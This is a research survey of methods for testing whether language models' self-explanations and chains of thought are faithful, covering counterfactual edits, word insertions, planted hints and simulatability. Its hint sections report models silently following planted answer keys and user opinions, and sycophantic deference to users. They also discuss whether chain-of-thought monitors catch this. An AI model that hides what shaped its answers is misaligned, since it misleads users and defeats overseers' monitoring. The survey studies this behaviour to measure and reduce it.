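To be sure of finding the smallest edit, one has to try every possible input. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) does this with tables small enough to cover completely. One table lists 1,920 imaginary people, one for every combination of 80 ages and 24 levels of education. A language model predicts whether each person earns more than $50,000. The researchers then ask the model to change the person's details so that its prediction would change, and give it the new details in a fresh conversation. The edit is valid if the prediction flips.

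They also measure how far a valid edit overshoots:

excess distance = *d*(original, proposed edit) − *d*(original, smallest edit that flips the answer).

Here *d* is the average difference across the features, with each difference divided by that feature's range. Suppose the model predicts a low income for someone aged 30, and the smallest edit that flips its prediction changes the age to 35. If the model proposes 50, the edit is valid, with an excess distance of (20/79 − 5/79)/2, or 0.09. If it proposes 34, the edit is smaller but invalid because it doesn't flip the prediction.

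The researchers tested seven models on this table and two others, about house prices and heart disease. They asked the models either for any edit that would change the answer or for the smallest such edit.

| | Any edit | Smallest edit |
|---|---|---|
| Valid edits, income table, average of seven models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Exactly the smallest edit, average over all tables | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Excess distance of OpenAI's o3: income, houses, heart disease | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

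Whether these models seem able to predict what would change their answers depends on which edits the evaluator asks for. Many of the valid edits were trivial. When o3 had to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it chose the largest house in the table 46% of the time, and a user learns almost nothing from that about where its answer changes. When asked for the smallest edit that would change the answer, the models usually made one that was too small.

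Mayne and colleagues rule out unstable predictions as the main cause of the invalid edits, because 91.4% of one Llama model's invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the income question. They also rule out poor arithmetic for o3, which always picked the nearest of four candidates in a separate test. In 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, there was no attempt to predict the model's own answer, and the traces often described the task as if it concerned some other model. Telling the model to predict its own answer only raised the share of valid edits from 21.4% to 23.3%.

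*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* is more encouraging. Ten Llama and Qwen models edited movie reviews and sentence pairs, and with each doubling in model size, the edits flipped the model's answer 12 percentage points more often. The study with tables found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance. Different measures may partly explain this. With free text, nobody knows the smallest edit that would flip the answer, so the newer study could measure only how close an edit stayed to the original, not how much larger it was than necessary. It also found a similar tradeoff. When models first had to identify the key words, their edits were smaller and overlapped more with the evidence people had marked, but flipped the answer less often.

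### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

Most self-explanations give reasons rather than propose an edit. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) tests such explanations by inserting words into the input. If the answer changes, the inserted words must have mattered, so the new explanation should mention them. The test counts the explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't mention them.

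In one example, a model compares a description of a man in a black suit with the statement "A tall person in a suit" and answers "neutral", meaning the statement may or may not be true. After the researchers insert "blue" before "suit", the answer becomes "contradiction". The explanation is "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the color.

The test uses two edit generators. One inserts random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. The other is a trained editor, similar to MiCE's, that proposes insertions likely to change the answer. Each tries four words or phrases at each of four positions. The table shows how often the explanation left out the inserted text when the answer changed, for four ways of building a system from the language model T5, tested on e-SNLI.

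| System | Random words | Editor's insertions |
|---|---|---|
| One model, explains without seeing its answer | 60.4% | 46.1% |
| Two models, one explains and the other then answers | 54.3% | 52.7% |
| One model, explains the answer it has given | 54.9% | 41.3% |
| Two models, one explains every possible answer and the other chooses | 57.8% | 45.7% |

The system that explains before answering looks the most faithful of the four when the test inserts random words, but the least faithful with the editor's insertions. All four look more faithful with the editor's insertions. Atanasova and colleagues suggest this may be because random words are often rare and the system seldom uses them in explanations.

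However, the editor changed the answer for 50% to 60% of inputs, compared with 35% to 39% for random words. In every system, it therefore exposed unfaithful explanations for a larger share of all inputs. Trying more words or positions could expose still more, and Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading any of these rates as an overall level of unfaithfulness. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses a different generator, a GPT model that writes 20 coherent insertions for each input.

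### Scoring the size of the shift

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) raise two objections to the insertion test in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. An explanation can pass by repeating the whole input, since it then mentions every inserted word. The test also uses a threshold, so a word that moves a label's probability from 49% to 51% can count as important, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not.

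Their alternative is to measure how far each inserted word shifts the model's probabilities, and to check whether explanations mention the words with large shifts more often than those with small ones. If *P* and *Q* are the probabilities before and after the insertion, the shift is

TVD = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|, summed over the labels *y*.

In one example, inserting "joyous" before "horses" lowered the probability of "neutral" from 75.0% to 4.9% and raised "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%. "Entailment" stayed at 0.1%. The shift is half the sum of the two changes, (0.701 + 0.708) / 2, or about 0.70.

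The score is the correlation between the shifts and the mentions:

CCT = (*a* − *b*)/*s* · √(*m*(1 − *m*)).

Here *a* is the average shift for words the explanations mention, *b* is the average shift for words they leave out, *s* is the standard deviation of all the shifts, and *m* is the share of words mentioned.

In nine of the paper's examples from Llama 2 70B, the explanations mention "takeout" (a shift of 0.92), "joyous" (0.70), "gloriously" (0.21) and "badly" (0.02). They leave out "corrupt" (0.07), "prominent" (0.02), "shaky" (0.02), "deliriously" (0.01) and "wholesome" (0.00). So *a* is 0.4625, *b* is 0.024, *s* is 0.326 and *m* is 4/9, which gives a correlation of 0.67. All nine explanations pass the original test, because only "takeout" and "joyous" changed the answer and both are mentioned. They would also pass if each repeated its input in full, but the correlation would then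 be undefined because the mentions would no longer vary.

The two scores can disagree across full datasets. When Llama 2 70B answered first and then explained, 24.1% of its explanations counted as unfaithful under the original test on commonsense questions (ECQA), compared with 70.0% on a task of spotting which of two sentences defies common sense (ComVE). By the correlation score, the ComVE explanations were more faithful, at 0.172 compared with 0.083 for ECQA. The ECQA explanations tend to repeat much of the question, so they mention important and unimportant words alike.

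The ranking of models can change too. When the models explained before answering on e-SNLI, the 7B model looked slightly better than the 13B model on the original test (43.5% unfaithful against 45.5%) but worse by correlation (0.141 against 0.189). These gaps are small. The 70B model beat both smaller models on e-SNLI and ComVE under either score.

The size of the shift in probabilities turned out to matter rather little. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 75 models, replaced it with a yes or no for whether the answer changed, but kept the correlation. This simpler score accounted for 92% of the variance in the graded one, while the original test accounted for 9%. The main improvement therefore came from penalizing explanations for mentioning words that don't matter.

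### Long and short explanations

Correlation has its own bias, which depends on how often the inserted words change the answer. Let *T* be the share of answer-changing words that explanations mention, *F* the share of other words they mention, and *k* the ratio of answer-changing words to the rest. The yes-or-no version of the correlation is then

φ = √*k* (*T* − *F*) / √((*Tk* + *F*)((1 − *T*)*k* + 1 − *F*)).

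Suppose a model's short explanations have *T* = 0.5 and *F* = 0.1, and its long ones have *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.4.

| | Half of insertions change the answer | 1.4% change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanations | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Long explanations | 0.52 | 0.12 |

The long explanations score higher than the short ones when half the insertions change the answer, but lower when few do. The explanations are equally good at mentioning what matters in both columns, so an evaluator can reverse the result by inserting words that change the answer more or less often.

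The 1.4% figure is the real rate for Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE. Siegel and colleagues found that this model looked more faithful by correlation when they asked for concise explanations than when they asked for comprehensive ones. They now prefer a score that combines *T* and *F* across five length instructions, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". The score runs from 0.5 for useless explanations to 1 for perfect ones and doesn't depend on *k*. But *T* and *F* can still depend on which words the evaluator inserts, as they did when Atanasova and colleagues switched from random words to an editor.

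Faithfulness rose with task accuracy under all the measures in the follow-up, and larger models did better than smaller ones in the same family. Siegel and colleagues caution that these are commonsense tasks, where a competent model's real reasons are probably also the ones a person would find plausible. A model could therefore score well by giving humanlike reasons, even if it had no ability to report its own.

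All these scores also count a word as mentioned only if the word itself appears. An explanation that calls "blue" irrelevant therefore counts as mentioning it, while one that uses a synonym doesn't.

### Odd sentences and redundant reasons

Random insertions produce phrases such as "a takeout person". In the 2024 study, the researchers used a language model to select the most natural 20% of sentences. They later found many odd sentences even among those, so they kept only 5% in the follow-up. In 2026, Mayne and colleagues still objected that random insertions make the input less like natural data.

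Odd phrasing from an inserted word makes a changed answer harder to interpret. In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B had to decide whether a man sweeping the ground near a building was outdoors. Inserting "greyish" before "building" moved its answer from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment", but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping. Siegel and colleagues call the explanation unfaithful because it left out a word that had a large effect. But if "brick" or "old" in the same place would have had the same effect, an explanation that cited the color would also mislead. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note that even removing a comma can change a language model's answer, and argue that evaluators should measure this sensitivity separately. A simple way would be to try several unrelated adjectives in the same place.

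Inserting one word at a time misses overdetermination, just as removing one at a time does. If the toy classifier's input is "The plot is not good" and the evaluator inserts "dull" before "plot", the output stays "negative". An explanation that mentions both "dull" and "not good" is correct, but mentioning "dull" lowers its score because the correlation is computed as if the word didn't matter. Mayne and colleagues' 2026 test allows for this kind of interaction by comparing real records that differ in up to two features.

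## Hints planted in the prompt

Most random word insertions don't change a model's answer, so evaluators can save effort by inserting something that often does, such as a hint that a different answer is correct. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The evaluator adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" and asks again. If the model now answers C, the hint almost certainly caused the change, so a faithful chain of thought should include the hint as a reason for the new answer.

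*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The evaluator records the model's answer to the plain question, picks one of the other options at random, and adds a hint that favors it. The evaluator then counts only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option. The chain of thought passes if it mentions the hint in any wording, and the score is the share of switches that pass.

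The only test edit is removing the hint, and the evaluator already knows its effect from running the model with and without the hint. This makes a failure easy to interpret but leaves the rest of the chain of thought untested. Some answer changes also happen by chance. In Hase and Potts' experiments, two runs of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on the same question without a hint gave different answers 4% of the time.

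As with inserted words, a model can get a perfect score by attributing every answer to the hint, because the test excludes questions where the hint made no difference.

### How often models mention the hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. They swayed models with suggested answers and with example questions whose answers followed a positional pattern, and the chains of thought mentioned neither (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

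Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, not counting one kind of hint that only reordered the options. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the variation.

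Young also scored the same cases a second way, with a keyword search followed by a panel of three models when the search found nothing.

| What the hint cites | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
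| The answer the automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the highest rate with keywords and panel but the second-lowest with Claude, probably because the keyword search passes any chain of thought that mentions the professor, whereas Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. The ranking of models changes too. Qwen3.5-27B comes first of the 12 with keywords and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude, at 68.3%.

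DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% for faithfulness with Claude as judge, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported with the same general kinds of hint. Young suggests three reasons: the hints were more explicit, the judge defined acknowledgment more broadly, and the hosted model may have been updated.

The result also depends on which text the evaluator reads. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%, so a user who saw only its answers would not learn about the hint.

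Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, several of them newer and closed. They put a wrong answer in the metadata of graduate-level science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. To allow for chance, they took the share of questions on which a model silently followed the hint and subtracted the share on which it chose the same option without the hint. The result ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5.

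This number combines how often a model follows hints with how often it fails to mention them, and a high rate of one doesn't imply a high rate of the other. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints the most often but was in the middle for failing to mention them. GPT-5.5 failed to mention them the most often but followed them only moderately often.

With harder hints, where a model had to calculate the hinted answer, silent following fell to roughly the chance level for most models, and GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Emmons and colleagues had found this pattern in Google's Gemini models in 2025. They argued that a model has to write out any calculation it can't do silently, which makes its use of the hint visible. However, Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether the models failed to decode the harder hints silently or were less likely to follow a hint once they had to reason about it openly.

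### Training models to admit a hint's influence

Hase and Potts use hints to train models as well as test them. Their method, Counterfactual Simulation Training, rewards a model when its chain of thought helps a simulator (another language model) predict the model's answer to an edited question. The simulator receives the question with the hint, the chain of thought and the answer, then predicts what the model would answer without the hint. A second simulator makes the same prediction without the chain of thought. If the first simulator predicts more accurately, the chain of thought has added useful information.

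Six hints were used for training and six others were kept for testing. One training hint marks an option with the comment "correct answer, do not show to LLM". One test hint is a statement that the user got the answer from a Ouija board. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the training hints changed gpt-oss-120b's answer 35% of the time, and the test hints changed it 16% of the time.

When a chain of thought misleads the simulator, the model rewrites it to say whether the hint changed the answer. Training then makes the rewritten version more likely and the original less likely. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's donut and says they think it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b sided with the user without mentioning the user's opinion. Afterward, it argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."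 It still deferred to the user, which the method allows because it rewards honesty about the influence, not resistance to it.

Plain accuracy would be a poor score here. If hints change 16% of answers, a simulator that always predicts "no influence" is right 84% of the time. Hase and Potts instead use the G-mean:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false positive rate)).

Recall is the share of real influences that the simulator detects, and the false positive rate is how often it predicts an influence where there was none. Always predicting "no influence" gives a recall of 0, and always predicting an influence gives a false positive rate of 1. Either way the G-mean is 0, so blaming the hint every time no longer gives a good score.

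On SNLI's sentence pairs, training raised recall from 12% to 87% and kept false positives below 3%. At a false positive rate of 3%, the G-mean would rise 58 points, from √(0.12 × 0.97) = 0.34 to √(0.87 × 0.97) = 0.92. Hase and Potts report smaller gains of 31 to 48 points across four datasets, with a headline figure of 35, so their recall figures don't quite match their G-means.

Asking for honesty helped much less than training. Telling Qwen3-235B exactly how the test worked raised its G-mean on MMLU by 11 points, while training raised it by 36.

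The training barely worked for hints that argue against an answer, such as the comment "INCORRECT answer, do not show to LLM". Qwen3-235B's G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for supporting hints but only from 53% to 57% for opposing ones, even though Hase and Potts trained on the opposing hints directly. The model learned the training examples perfectly but didn't generalize to new questions. Before training, its chains of thought were more informative about opposing hints than about supporting ones, so the direction of the hint also affects how faithful an untrained model looks.

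### General edits in place of hints

In a separate set of experiments, Hase and Potts had a language model write the edited questions. The model might reverse a question, changing "which organisms appear first after a forest fire?" to "which appear last?", or change the subject, replacing a question about salt water with one about the atmosphere of Venus.

The test included only edits on which the simulator and the tested model disagreed about the correct answer. Otherwise, the simulator could often predict the model's answer by answering the question itself, and the chain of thought would make no difference. The filter makes the test more sensitive to the reasoning, but it also makes the neighborhood depend on which simulator is used. The scores also don't show how well the reasoning predicts answers to ordinary related questions.

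Training raised the simulator's accuracy on these edits by about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, some of the gain came from more informative reasoning. The simulator's advantage from seeing the chain of thought grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on questions about justice. On the other two, the model's answers became easier to predict with or without the reasoning. There was no gain on MMLU.

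In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) cite the gains of 35 and 2 points as evidence that strong results on hints may overstate how well a method works in general. But the two gains are measured differently. The 2 points are accuracy, while the 35 points are G-mean, which Hase and Potts' abstract mislabels as accuracy. Raising recall from 12% to 87% with constant false positives adds 58 points to the G-mean. If hints change 16% of answers, the same improvement adds only 0.16 × 75 = 12 points to accuracy, and if they change 35%, it adds 26. Both are well above 2, so the training probably helped more with hints, but the ratio of 35 to 2 doesn't measure how much more.

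A better reason for caution is that training on one kind of edit didn't improve results on the other, although Karvonen and colleagues find that training on naturally occurring behaviors carries over to hints. Hase and Potts also reversed the order, so that the model explained its answer to a plain question and the simulator predicted its answer after a hint was added. The model had to guess which hint to discuss, and its explanation didn't help the simulator if, for example, it discussed an answer key when the edit would add a professor. In the usual hint test, the model can see the one feature the evaluator will change, whereas general edits can change almost anything. Hase and Potts suggest that this may be why the gains on general edits were small.

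### Does leaving out the hint prove unfaithfulness?

The argument for treating the omission as clear evidence is that it misleads readers about what the model would do without the hint. Suppose a chain of thought argues for C on scientific grounds and never mentions the professor. A reader would expect the model to still answer C when the hint is removed, but it answers B. Young warns that monitoring such text gives "a false sense of security".

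Zaman and Srivastava reply that the chain of thought may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many components, so any written account of it has to leave things out. They first reproduced the usual result on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, where at least 80% of chains of thought failed in every setting, and then examined the failures in other ways.

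One check replaces the whole chain of thought with "..." and counts the original chain as faithful if the answer changes. More than 20% of the failures passed this check in many settings, and up to 60% did in one.

Another check samples many chains of thought for the same question. If *c* of *n* samples mention the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* does is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*).

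For the professor hint, one Gemma model reached nearly 0.9 with 16 samples, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava think the rise suggests that the model often leaves the hint out for lack of space. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its samples would also reach 0.89 with 16 samples, and users normally read only one. For hints in metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples made little difference to these models. Zaman and Srivastava argue that this contrast is evidence against random disclosure, but extra samples would also make little difference if the mention rate were close to zero.

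The third check separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability of the hinted answer given question *x* and chain of thought *c*, and let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the versions with the hint. Then

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

To measure the indirect effect, the evaluator removes the hint from the question and appends the reasoning the model wrote when the hint was present. With the professor hint, this reasoning significantly raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three models on all three datasets, even though it never mentioned the professor. The chain of thought therefore influenced the answer, rather than only justifying one the model had already chosen.

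These checks show that the text affects the answer, but not that it tells the reader why the model gave that answer. If the professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument for C, that argument will push the model toward C wherever the evaluator pastes it, and deleting it may change the answer back, but the reader still doesn't find out about the professor. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test usefully measures whether a model reports a known influence, and claim only that a missing mention doesn't prove unfaithfulness by itself. That seems right if a chain of thought is a partial account, but someone using it to predict the answer without the hint will be misled whether or not the omission counts as unfaithful.

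The compression defense is weaker when the influence is already in words. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) plants the hint inside the model's own reasoning. One planted passage tells the model to leave Einstein out of its answer because it hates humans. A milder one gives the reason that pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. The models followed such passages but did not disclose their influence.

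A chain of thought can also show that a model used a hint without mentioning the hint. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, gave models math problems too hard for them to solve, along with hints to the answers. OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning, but not the hint, and judged whether the model had used one. It correctly identified 99.3% of the cases with hints and 96.2% of those without. It did about as well when the hints were simple enough for the models to understand without written reasoning, even though the models often didn't mention those hints.

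This is strong evidence that an unfaithful chain of thought can still be useful to a monitor. But the setup probably made detection easier, because when a model gives the correct answer to a problem it can't solve, its working tends to have an obvious gap. On a multiple-choice question, a model can more easily write a plausible argument for the hinted option.

### Artificial and ignored hints

Few real users paste a fake answer key above their question. Hase and Potts concede that their hints are somewhat artificial and not tied to any specific threat. A high score shows that a model reports this kind of influence, but the model may still fail to report others, such as the influence of a patient's race on its answer to a medical question.

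Some models also ignore hints, which leaves few cases to score. In METR's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time and kept trying to solve the problem. But all 11 models in Dhoot and colleagues' October 2026 study followed simple hints more often than chance, and GPT-5.5 did so without mentioning them on a large share of questions.

When a model rarely follows hints, the cases where it does may be unusual. METR points out that a model might follow a hint mainly when it can easily use the hint without writing anything down, or when it is already behaving deceptively, and either would distort the score. METR therefore wrote a prompt that made the models use the hints reliably. This produced enough cases to study, but METR acknowledges that the prompt may also have made the models mention the hints more often.

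## Predicting the model's answers to related questions

The hint test covers only one influence, which the evaluator chose and planted. Readers of an explanation usually want to know more, such as whether the model would have given a slightly different patient the same diagnosis. Counterfactual simulatability measures how well a simulator, usually another language model, can predict the model's answers to related questions after reading the explanation.

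### What the explanation adds

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested language models' self-explanations this way, using follow-up questions written by other language models. Mayne and colleagues (2026) use one of those questions to show how the test can go wrong. A model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The follow-up asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation shows that the model compares weights, but the simulator also has to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs. If it gets this wrong, the explanation loses a point even though it may be faithful. The more a follow-up depends on facts outside the explanation, the more the test measures the simulator's knowledge.

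Chen and colleagues scored only the simulator's accuracy after it had read the explanation. That score can be high even for a useless explanation, because the simulator might have predicted the answers without it. Later studies therefore have the simulator make each prediction twice, once with the explanation and once with only the original question and the model's answer. The difference in accuracy is called the simulatability gain.

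An explanation can produce a gain only on follow-ups where the model does something the simulator wouldn't otherwise expect. Suppose the toy classifier's original review is "The acting is dull". If the follow-up is "The acting is superb", a simulator will predict "positive" with or without an explanation, so even the correct explanation produces no gain. If the follow-up is "The acting is tedious", a simulator without an explanation will probably predict "negative", which is wrong because the classifier ignores "tedious", and the correct explanation fixes the error.

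An accurate simulator also leaves less room for improvement. Mayne and colleagues allow for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀),

where *a*₀ is the accuracy without the explanation and *a*₁ the accuracy with it. For Qwen 3 32B, simulators were right 71.18% of the time without its explanations and 81.44% with them. The normalized gain is 0.1026/0.2882, or about 36%. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the simulators did better without the explanation.

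Normalizing can change which model looks better. Qwen 3 8B's explanations raised simulators' accuracy by 8.1 points, and Gemini 3 Flash's raised it by 7.8. But simulators already predicted Gemini's answers more accurately without explanations, so Gemini's normalized gain is higher, at 30.8% compared with Qwen's 29.2%.

### Neighbors from tables of records

Mayne and colleagues find three faults in earlier neighborhoods. First, tests that change one concept at a time can't show whether an explanation captures how features interact, and they can produce impossible inputs. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method of this kind to tables of records, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Second, random word insertions and freely written follow-ups are often irrelevant or unlike real inputs. Third, distant questions, like the one about the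 dollar bill, test outside knowledge.

They instead pair each record in a dataset with another record that differs in at most two features. They took 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, including ones on heart disease, diabetes, income and employees who quit. A template turns each record into a short description. The model being tested answers a yes-or-no question about the first record and explains its answer. Five other models then predict its answer for the second record.

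These pairs are more realistic than invented edits, but they aren't all real. The employee dataset is synthetic, and a program generated the scenarios in the seventh dataset, which is about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The procedure also skips any record with fewer than ten close neighbors, so the test leaves out unusual people, for whom a doctor or lender might most want an explanation.

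The explanations helped for all 18 models, with normalized gains from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. A gain of 100% was impossible because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Even a simulator that always predicted the model's most common answer to each question would have achieved a normalized gain of only 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B.

The topic affected the normalized gain more than the model did. Averaged over all models, it was 42.8% on the diabetes records but 6.0% on the car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's explanations had a gain of 33.7% overall but −30.4% on the dilemmas, so whether they look helpful or harmful depends on which questions the evaluator includes.

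Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five simulators make a wrong prediction after seeing it, as happened with between 5% and 15% of each model's explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve into the men, so its explanation was clearly misleading. But the 5% to 15% also includes cases in which the simulators would have been wrong without the explanation, so it overstates how often explanations cause the error.

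The evaluator also chooses the limit of two features. Mayne and colleagues repeated the test with limits of one, three and five, though only on Qwen 3 32B. Explanations still helped, but the gain shrank as the limit rose, so a figure such as 36% depends on the limit used. One would expect this pattern if a self-explanation describes the model's behavior mainly near the original input.

### Follow-up questions written for the test

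Most questions don't come from a table, so someone has to write the related questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared seven ways of writing them for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?". GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 each wrote one set of related questions.

The other four sets draw on the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect each other to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. These edits replace a key term with a related one, change a quantifier (from "all birds" to "some birds"), add background facts, or reverse an assumption. One original question is whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. With an assumption reversed, it becomes whether they could if someone first modified them to match the size,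 shape and weight of bowling pins.

Hong and Roth used GPT-3.5 Turbo as a weaker simulator and GPT-4.1 as a stronger one. Either could decline to guess, which counted as an error. The table shows how many percentage points GPT-4's chains of thought added to the simulators' accuracy. The fourth column recalculates GPT-4.1's gain as if it had flipped a coin whenever it declined. The last column shows results from 28 people, who had to guess every time and saw both GPT-4's chains of thought and explanations it gave after answering.

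| Follow-up questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 with coin flips | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 30.1 | 20.5 | 10.1 | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 33.1 | 14.9 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 30.0 | 18.0 | 8.6 | 0 |
| Reversed assumption | 30.7 | 18.6 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Added facts | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 6 |
| Replaced term | 33.2 | 15.1 | 7.9 | 4 |
| Changed quantifier | 31.1 | 23.4 | 10.0 | 2 |

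The explanations are the same in every row, so the differences within a model's column come from the follow-up questions. The kind of edit that gives the largest gain also depends on the simulator. Hong and Roth tested six combinations of explained model and explanation type, and replacing a term gave the largest gain in four of them with the weaker simulator but in only one with the stronger. Adding facts barely worked as a test with GPT-4.1, because it already predicted 82% of those answers without an explanation.

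The language models were told to write follow-ups whose answers they could confidently guess from the original answer. This probably favors questions that need no explanation. Without seeing an explanation, GPT-4.1 predicted 66% of the answers to GPT-4's follow-ups, compared with about a third of the answers after a quantifier was changed or a term was replaced.

A large part of the gain comes from the simulators attempting more questions when they have the explanation. On questions with changed quantifiers, GPT-4.1 attempted 39% without the explanation and 66% with it, but about 85% of its attempts were correct in both cases. If coin flips replace the refusals, its gain falls from 23.4 points to 10.0, and the lead over GPT-3.5's questions disappears.

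People's accuracy rose only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. This suggests that the explanations were more persuasive than informative. Each kind of follow-up had only 100 questions, so the differences between rows amount to a few answers.

### Changing one concept at a time

Editing single words can miss the influence of a concept that appears throughout a question. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton and colleagues change a concept, such as a job candidate's gender, wherever it appears. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of medical advice from language models, they use a second language model to write realistic edited questions and a Bayesian hierarchical model, a statistical method that pools information across related estimates, to work out how much each concept matters. The 2026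 study's own test uses a cruder edit, deleting the relevant text, and records only whether the answer changes.

In one of Matton and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 chooses between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man (A) and a 26-year-old woman (B). Over 100 trials, the model picked A 26% of the time. When only the genders were swapped, it picked A 70% of the time, but none of the explanations gave gender as a reason. They mentioned traits and skills in about 85% of cases and age in 62% to 72%. The study's faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between a concept's effect on the answer and how often the explanations cite it.

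Matton also co-wrote a follow-up study, *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers try to fix omissions by changing the answer instead of the explanation. They ask the model a question, have a second model delete every concept that the explanation didn't credit, and ask again in a new conversation. If the explanation leaves out gender, the model has to choose a nurse without knowing anyone's gender.

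They tested this on multiple-choice questions with a planted opinion about the answer, and compared it with simply telling the model to ignore such opinions. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Measure | Ordinary prompt | Told to ignore opinions | Uncredited concepts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential hints that the explanation mentions | 0.225 | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Correlation between effect and credit | 0.274 | 0.475 | 0.873 |
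| Normalized gain | −0.083 | −0.025 | 0.211 |

With the instruction to ignore opinions, the model scores much lower on the first measure of faithfulness and higher on the second. This is probably because the first measure covers only the hints that still change the answer, while the second, a correlation, also rises when a hint has little effect and the explanation gives it little credit. The score in the last column is perfect by design, because any hint missing from the explanation is removed before the model answers again.

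With the ordinary prompt, the normalized gain was slightly negative for Qwen, though the margin of error includes zero, and clearly negative for Gemma 4 12B, at −0.190. Mayne and colleagues used the same formula and found positive gains for all 18 of their models. Luo and colleagues computed the gain on questions they had selected because the hint flipped the model's answer, so their test concentrates on an influence that the explanations usually leave out.

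### Experiments on behavior in real conversations

The tests so far start from questions that an evaluator has collected or written. Karvonen and colleagues start from odd things that models do in ordinary use. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps. For the evaluation data, they work like this:

1. Run the model 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
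2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flag unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behavior, which stays fixed from then on.
3. Have an agent run about 10 to 15 experiments to find the cause. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behavior occurs.
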